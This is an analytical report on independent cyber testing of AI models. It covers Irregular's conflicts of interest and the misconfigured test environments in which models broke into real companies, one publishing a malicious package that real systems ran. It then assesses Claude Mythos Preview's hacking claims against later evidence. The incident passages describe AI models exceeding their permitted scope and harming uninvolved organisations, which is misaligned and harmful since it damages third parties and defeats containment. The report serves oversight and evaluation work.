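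The benchmark also gets easier over time because researchers publish flaws that were unknown when it was built. Irregular therefore warns against comparing a June result with a September one, even on the same version of the challenges. A fair comparison requires retesting the older model, which only someone with access to the private challenges can do.

### What payment could change

Irregular gives outsiders scores from the same tests for competing companies' models, which they would struggle to get from the developers. Even AISI, which has its own tests, supports its results by citing Irregular's finding that success on hard tasks rose from near zero to about 60%. XBOW also compares models from several developers, but it sells a product built on them.

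Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) repeats CNBC's assessment that Irregular is one of very few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests of AI models, along with the non-profit METR and the public benefit corporation Apollo Research. Rules are also adding to the demand for testing. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risks, unless an exception applies, such as failing to find one.

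A developer can stop hiring a tester whose reports it dislikes, which may tempt the tester to soften its findings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer is worth $6 million to the tester over the next few years, and a harsh report makes the customer 10 percentage points more likely to leave. The harsh report then costs the tester an expected $600,000. If the tester would lose $40 million in business when the public discovered it had softened its findings, honest reporting is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above 1.5%.

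Even that low standard is harder to meet when tests are private, because outsiders can't rerun them. Government testing of the same models makes discovery more likely, since a tester that played down a model's skill could be embarrassed when AISI contradicted it a few weeks later. The shortage of testers also helps, because a developer with few alternatives can't easily punish the tester it has, though it also can't easily replace a careless one.

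Irregular also has an opposing interest, because its sales grow when people fear AI hacking. Its launch statement calls misuse of AI hacking skill one of the "natural byproduct[s]" of more intelligent systems. The two interests do not necessarily cancel out, because a tester could please its customers by reassuring the public about each model on sale and help its own business by warning about future models.

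The two Muse Spark reports fit this pattern, though they are also consistent with an honest assessment of a weak model. In both, Irregular concludes that the model "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape in its current form". It repeats this verdict in the second report even though the new model had finished a full scenario and, in Irregular's view, notably helped highly skilled practitioners. Irregular does not say in either report what result would change the verdict. It also announced in the first report that Meta had become a customer, and it opens its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by acknowledging OpenAI's commitment to testing. These friendly remarks make the reports read partly like announcements of a business partnership, though they do not prove that the findings are too lenient.

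The title of the report on GPT-6 Astra describes a "sharp increase" in cyber capability, which is some evidence of Irregular's independence. The evidence would be stronger if Irregular had published the report before OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. The most useful evidence would be a case where Irregular published a worse result than its customer wanted, but there is no clear public example.

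### One environment, four developers

The incidents became known because of a different one, the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Anthropic says the break-in happened during a CyberGym test. Frenkel attributes that test to Irregular, but OpenAI (2026) says its incident involving Irregular was separate from the break-in.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three happened in Irregular's environments.

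Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

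Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester that performs 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in if the runs were independent. They were not, since four of the six came from a single badly set up test. The risk is therefore concentrated in particular environments, so checking each environment before use could prevent much of it.

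Anthropic's first count was also too low. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as these. The wider scan found all four known incidents, which is a good sign that it would have caught others like them.

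The other developers disclosed their cases separately:

| Developer | Made public in 2026 | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A break-in at a real website that shared the fictional target's name |
| Meta | Early August | A breach of one outside organisation, with few details |
| Google | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies' systems |

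Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the disclosures took seven weeks, although Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. Constantin argues that the shared cause changes what the story means, because four developers separately losing control of their models would be stronger evidence about the models than one supplier's misconfiguration is.

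The delay is the best public evidence on whose interests Irregular puts first. In early August it refused to say whether other customers had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month it wrote that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until September. Irregular had a reasonable duty of confidentiality to its customers, but the delay left the public thinking three developers were involved when Irregular apparently knew of four.

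Irregular's account was also hard to check. It traced the problem to a single scenario, in which a model helps a dishonest employee get at company data, while Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward points out that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. He also complains that an outside reader could not test any of the claims. AISI had been more open when it disclosed its own incident in August, naming the models and listing 19 unsanctioned actions.

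Irregular wrote that the break-in at the company with the shared name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. This is fair about the models' skill but less convincing about their behaviour, which Irregular's statement also covered. On this point Anthropic, the customer, was harsher about its own models than Irregular was. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but withdrew much of that after a longer investigation. When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

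### New conditions for outside testers

In November Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had fixed this on the day it found out, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that the company had also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular promised more human review, repeated checks that fictional names do not match real ones, and a white paper on safe testing. Nevo told Calcalist that the company still has "a lot to improve."

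OpenAI and Anthropic, Irregular's two best-known customers, kept working with the company while they investigated its serious mistake. They may have judged that the problem was fixed, or they may have had few alternatives.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them by the end of August with new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards:

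- The environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation.
- Testers should first ask the model itself to try to escape, under close supervision, and should check that each task can be solved.
- The prompt should state which systems are off limits, as an instruction and not as a description. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
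- A monitor should watch each run and stop any that leaves the permitted area.

OpenAI also said it would give outside testers recommended security controls. These measures address the failures directly, but they also let a developer set some of the conditions for outside tests of its models. Anthropic and the tester now have to decide together whether a test that needs internet access can run safely. If developers refused such access too readily, the tests would be less realistic and the scores might be too low.

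Lahav argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", which may include controlled internet access. Real attackers go online to download tools and look up their targets. But many tests could provide copies of common tools and websites inside a sealed environment. The organisations that the models broke into had also never agreed to the risk.

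Anthropic turned to METR for the investigation itself, and their agreement is an example of how an outside assessor can have more independence. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

Regulators have focused on the developers. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about the incidents at Irregular. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use.

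Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Fines of that size would give developers a strong reason to inspect a supplier's environment before sending it a model.

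The EU's AI Act may not cover these tests, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption applies, developers could face stricter EU rules for a model on sale with its safeguards on than for the same model in a supplier's test environment with its safeguards off.

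## Claims and evidence in the launch of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it treated the model as too skilled at hacking for general sale and gave it only to chosen partners, through Project Glasswing. It was hard for outsiders to tell that day whether the announcement was an honest warning or an exaggerated advertisement, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched and the company couldn't safely publish the details. Most of the evidence that helps to answer that question came out over the next seven months.

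### Three documents from one launch

Anthropic wrote the announcement, *Project Glasswing*, for the general public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave researchers the technical details. The system card from Anthropic covers the model's abilities and risks in general and has seven pages on cyber. The three documents differ in how much they claim:

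| Subject | Announcement | Technical post | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of serious flaws | "Thousands", as a finding | Thousands, as an estimate from 198 checked reports | No total in the cyber section |
| Where the flaws are | Every major operating system and browser | The same, with most details withheld | Open-source and closed-source software |
| Exploit skill | A Linux exploit and benchmark scores | 181 Firefox exploits, with a footnote on the missing sandbox | The same test, plus a harder version |
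| Limits of the model | Hardly any | No remote exploit for Linux | Failures on an industrial range and a patched sandbox |

The claim about every major operating system covers flaws of very different severity. In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine that shares files over a network. In OpenBSD, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine. In Linux, it wrote exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, but several thousand scans produced no exploit that worked from another machine.

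The FreeBSD flaw also gives a rough idea of how much Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6. Another company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw with human guidance, and Mythos Preview did it without any.

The technical post and the card seem to disagree about whether the model can escape a sandbox. Carlini and colleagues describe an exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped a browser's sandbox. In the card, Anthropic reports that outside testers gave an early version of the model a properly configured, patched sandbox, and it found no new way out. Different sandboxes could explain this, but the announcement mentioned only the successes. People also helped with some of the browser work. In one case, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to extend its exploit until a web page could write to the core of the operating system.

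Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they caution that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, and it also produced several dozen other findings.

For a risk assessor, the most worrying claim is that beginners got a working exploit from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is only an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed. Software engineers at an AI company are also much more capable than most beginners.

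### How 198 checked reports became "thousands"

According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Carlini and colleagues explain that this number is based on the model's severity ratings of its own findings. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. If the other findings were as accurate, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

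Critics objected to the small number of checked reports. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a long attack on the launch, quotes a Tom's Hardware headline that called the model a sales pitch for this reason. But a random sample of 198 reports would give a decent estimate, with a margin of error on the 89% of about four percentage points either way. The main weakness is that Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe findings instead of a random sample, and the model may have been less accurate about the rest.

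Later reviews suggest that reviewers agree with the model's severity ratings less often than the April figure implied. On 22 May, Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing*. By then, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At the April rate of agreement, at least 89% would have kept such a rating.

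Anthropic was wrong to announce an estimate as a finding in April, but the number was still about right. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, and 62.4% of those is nearly 3,900. Partners had reported more than 10,000 others in their own software, though outsiders can't check that count.

flyingpenguin also points out that the system card has no count of vulnerabilities, and concludes that Anthropic's researchers had not put their names to the number. The card's cyber section indeed contains no total. But the conclusion is wrong, because Carlini and colleagues signed the technical post, which gives both the number and the reasoning behind it.

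Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of several secret reports and exploits so that people could check them later. It promised to release the documents after the software makers had fixed the flaws. Each fingerprint will then prove that Anthropic had exactly that document in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that before the release, the fingerprints prove nothing about what the documents contain.

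### 250 attempts on 50 kinds of Firefox crash

The best-known figure from the launch is 181 working Firefox exploits, against two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains the test more fully in the system card. The test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Mozilla had fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. In each run, the model received all the crashes and was told to start from one category. It then had to write an exploit that copied a secret to another folder. Anthropic ran each category five times, for a total of 250 runs, and gave half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running the attacker's code.

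Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without crashes from those two. The card presents the results as charts, and *Firefox 147*, a page of online notes on the card, transcribes the percentages:

| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | At least partial control, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | At least partial control, two bugs removed |
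|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The 72.4% and the 181 exploits are the same result, since 181 ÷ 250 = 0.724. It means that when a set of crashes includes one well suited to exploitation, Mythos Preview reliably picks it and usually completes the exploit. It doesn't mean that the model exploited 72% of the flaws, or 181 different ones. Anthropic counts four distinct bugs that Mythos Preview could use to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

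The 4.4% is a better guide to harder bugs, so it is more relevant to a browser whose makers have already removed the easy ones. It corresponds to 11 full exploits if Anthropic again ran the test 250 times, a number consistent with all the published percentages. The 72.4% matters more for software that still contains an easy bug, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control 85.2% of the time, as often as with them included, but it rarely turned a crash into a full exploit. A slightly better model might complete many more of these exploits.

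flyingpenguin reports the 4.4% correctly but goes too far in claiming that it makes Mythos Preview indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 wrote two full exploits in the harder version and Mythos Preview wrote 11. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. They weren't quite independent, because many runs used the same bugs, so the 2% is only rough. But Mythos Preview also got at least partial control in 213 runs, against 30 for Sonnet 4.6, which is far too large a gap for chance.

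The critics are right that the test was easier than attacking Firefox on somebody's computer, because the target was Firefox's JavaScript engine inside a test program, without the sandbox and some other defences. The 181 exploits are therefore good evidence of progress since Opus 4.6, which had the same advantages, but weak evidence that the model could take over an ordinary user's machine. Anthropic was still using the test in September, so the same caution applies to later models. A model could get a nearly perfect score on the standard version with just two particular bugs.

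### AISI's tests of two versions

The best outside evidence from April comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

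Three successes in ten attempts is a small sample, so the model's true success rate on that cyber range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. A gain of six steps is large, but it is not a different kind of performance. AISI described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, while Carlini and colleagues called the launch a "watershed moment for security".

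Some of the later argument about Mythos Preview came from confusing two versions of the model. Epoch AI explains that some testers had an early version, while the partners received a much stronger one in April. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, sceptics said it equalled Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version. The partners' version was clearly better at writing exploits, and it later completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower.

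### Small models and the showcased bugs

AISLE, a startup that sells AI vulnerability scanning, tested whether the bugs Anthropic presented at the launch required a model as strong as Mythos Preview. According to flyingpenguin, all eight open-weight models AISLE tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another, GPT-OSS-120b, also worked out the full published attack on OpenBSD.

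The main objection is that AISLE had shown the models where to look, which made the task easier than searching a whole codebase. Suppose a system has 1,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model flags that file, but also one in five of the others. Engineers would have to check about 200 false reports along with the real one. At the $150 per check used earlier, the checks would cost about $30,000, however cheap the model was.

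flyingpenguin suggests that Anthropic's harness gave Mythos Preview similar hints. The harness did tell each copy of the model to concentrate on one file. But it covered many files, beginning with those that the model itself had ranked as most likely to contain flaws, and nobody had told it which file held the bug. A last copy of the model then filtered out reports that were wrong or unimportant.

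A fair comparison would run small, cheap models through the same harness over the whole of OpenBSD, with the same budget, and count their false reports as well as their discoveries. Until someone does that, AISLE's test supports only the claim that such models can recognise some of the showcased flaws once something else has narrowed the search. This still weakens the announcement a little, because it presented those flaws as signs of an exceptional model.

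### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla tried an early version of Mythos Preview on all of Firefox and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which it released in April. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla's count is stronger evidence than Anthropic's "thousands" because Mozilla is responsible for the browser, and it accepted the findings and fixed them. The count also resolves flyingpenguin's complaint, made six days after the launch, that no partner had confirmed a specific finding.

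The count of 271 flaws is less clear as a comparison between models. Anthropic writes that it is more than ten times the number Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 had searched first and removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the later count more impressive. But Anthropic doesn't give the budget for either search, and a longer search would find more flaws even with the same model. Epoch AI adds that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw.

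False reports of memory corruption were already rare. Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported to it. A program can check whether an input corrupts memory, so even an older model can avoid such false positives. The greater precision that partners noticed in Mythos Preview probably mattered more for flaws that don't cause a crash.

### What AI scanners found in curl

In May curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported a much less impressive result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Mythos Preview had found only one flaw, of low severity, and had raised four false alarms by Epoch AI's count. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools.

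Epoch AI suggested that those earlier tools had already removed whatever Mythos Preview could have found. This is plausible, since curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. But the program was far from clean:

| Month in 2026 | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | One low-severity vulnerability |
| June | Many researchers, including AISLE | 18 CVEs in one release, six of them from AISLE |
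| August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing |
| August | AISLE | 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs |
| September | Anthropic, with OSS-Scanner | One high-severity vulnerability |
| October | Many researchers, including AISLE | 22 CVEs in one release, including the September flaw |
| November | Anthropic, with OSS-Scanner | 45 reports, five of them low-severity vulnerabilities |

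AISLE (2026) writes that Stenberg's post in May set off the wave of research behind June's record number of flaws. At least some of those flaws, including the oldest ever reported in curl, were already in the code when Mythos Preview searched it, so the model missed flaws that people and other systems found within weeks.

AISLE promoted the August result, which Fort (2026) calls "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. The comparison is stronger because Stenberg had publicly reported that the other searches found nothing before AISLE started. But AISLE would probably not have publicized a loss, and Fort gives no budget for any of the searches. Stenberg, who has no such interest in AISLE's sales, also supports its record. He writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other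 group or person.

Three weeks after that empty result, Anthropic reported the most serious flaw in curl for years. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) says the curl project had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. The new one was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. A malicious server could interrupt an upload, fill that memory with its own data and make curl run it.

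The attack is difficult in practice, as Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker has to know how memory is arranged on the victim's machine and fit their data into about 23 bytes. Most attempts would just crash curl. But Anthropic had sent a complete working demonstration, which Stenberg praised. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A report of an ordinary crash might have seemed much less urgent.

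Stenberg credits Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used OSS-Scanner, and presumes that the tool relied on Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic did not tell him which model found the September flaw or the 45 reports in November, so these results are evidence about Anthropic's scanning in general, not about Mythos Preview. The same tool found the worst flaw in years and, seven weeks later, a batch that Stenberg considered mostly trivial. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* counted 18 more CVEs waiting for the next release, so the supply of flaws has not run out.

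### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI used its index of cyber benchmarks to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), at a level the trend would have reached around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Most of these benchmarks test exploitation, so the result supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Much of the lead comes from a few hard tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Anthropic ran its own models. AISI's ranges, which don't depend on Anthropic, also contributed to the lead.

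For finding flaws, Epoch AI had to rely on public records. It counted the high and critical vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations and compared them with the 2025 level. The number was 142% above that baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, but that alone doesn't show that the new model was better at finding flaws, because the organisations were also searching much harder. A simple way to separate the two is

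flaws reported = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort

A rise of 262% means 3.62 times as many reports. If the organisations had tripled their effort, each unit of effort would have found only about 21% more flaws than before, and if they had quadrupled it, about 10% fewer. This calculation slightly understates the model's contribution, because each additional unit of effort usually finds fewer flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI was paying for similar work, but nobody has published the total effort at those 21 organisations.

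Opus 4.6 might therefore have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs. Carlini and colleagues write that the older model had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

The technical post also compares models given the same number of attempts, though Anthropic ran the test and outsiders can't repeat it. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on five tiers of severity. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the lowest two tiers and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two tiers and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

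Mythos Preview thus caused more than twice as many basic crashes per attempt as Opus 4.6. But it cost five times as much per token, so if both models used a similar number of tokens per attempt, Opus 4.6 would have produced more basic crashes per dollar. The price difference hardly matters for full control, because Opus 4.6 never achieved it in this test. These results fit Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview is clearly better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its practical advantage in finding them is unclear.

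### How the warning and the advertising theory have held up

The argument that the warning was genuine rests on how quickly Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 published memory flaws in Linux. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic also believed that it had found thousands of unpatched flaws. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, attackers could have found and used such flaws before software makers could fix them. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi predicted that a general release would cause "chaos".

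The advertising theory is more convincing if its proponents accept that the model was strong. Older models could already find serious flaws, and in April Anthropic combined a better model with a good harness, thousands of runs and a lot of money. It then presented the results of the whole effort as what the model could do alone.

Later evidence mostly supports the warning about exploits. The stronger version did better in AISI's tests, and Epoch AI's index and the Firefox results are also consistent with the warning. Partners confirmed many of the reported flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, with fewer false positives than its team would expect from human testers. Free access to the model may have made partners more generous in their assessments, but Cloudflare would gain little from inventing flaws in its own systems.

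The advertising theory is more plausible for Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. Reviewers lowered the severity of many findings, AISLE found flaws in curl that Mythos had missed, and no public test has compared old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Yet the announcement gave most prominence to the number of flaws found, which critics could most easily challenge.

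Anthropic was also right that defenders would struggle to keep up. By 22 May software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. The usual deadline is 90 days, so it was still early, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. A Cloud Security Alliance briefing, also titled *Project Glasswing*, counts 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities and 97 fixes. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that curl made its less serious reports public in October so that outsiders could help, because its maintainers were close to their limit.

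The prediction of chaos is harder to judge. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, and Fable 5 came with safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restrictions worked. Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. If one of them has open weights and no effective safeguards, attackers will be able to use it freely, and the rate of successful break-ins will be much better evidence of the danger than anything Anthropic published at the launch.
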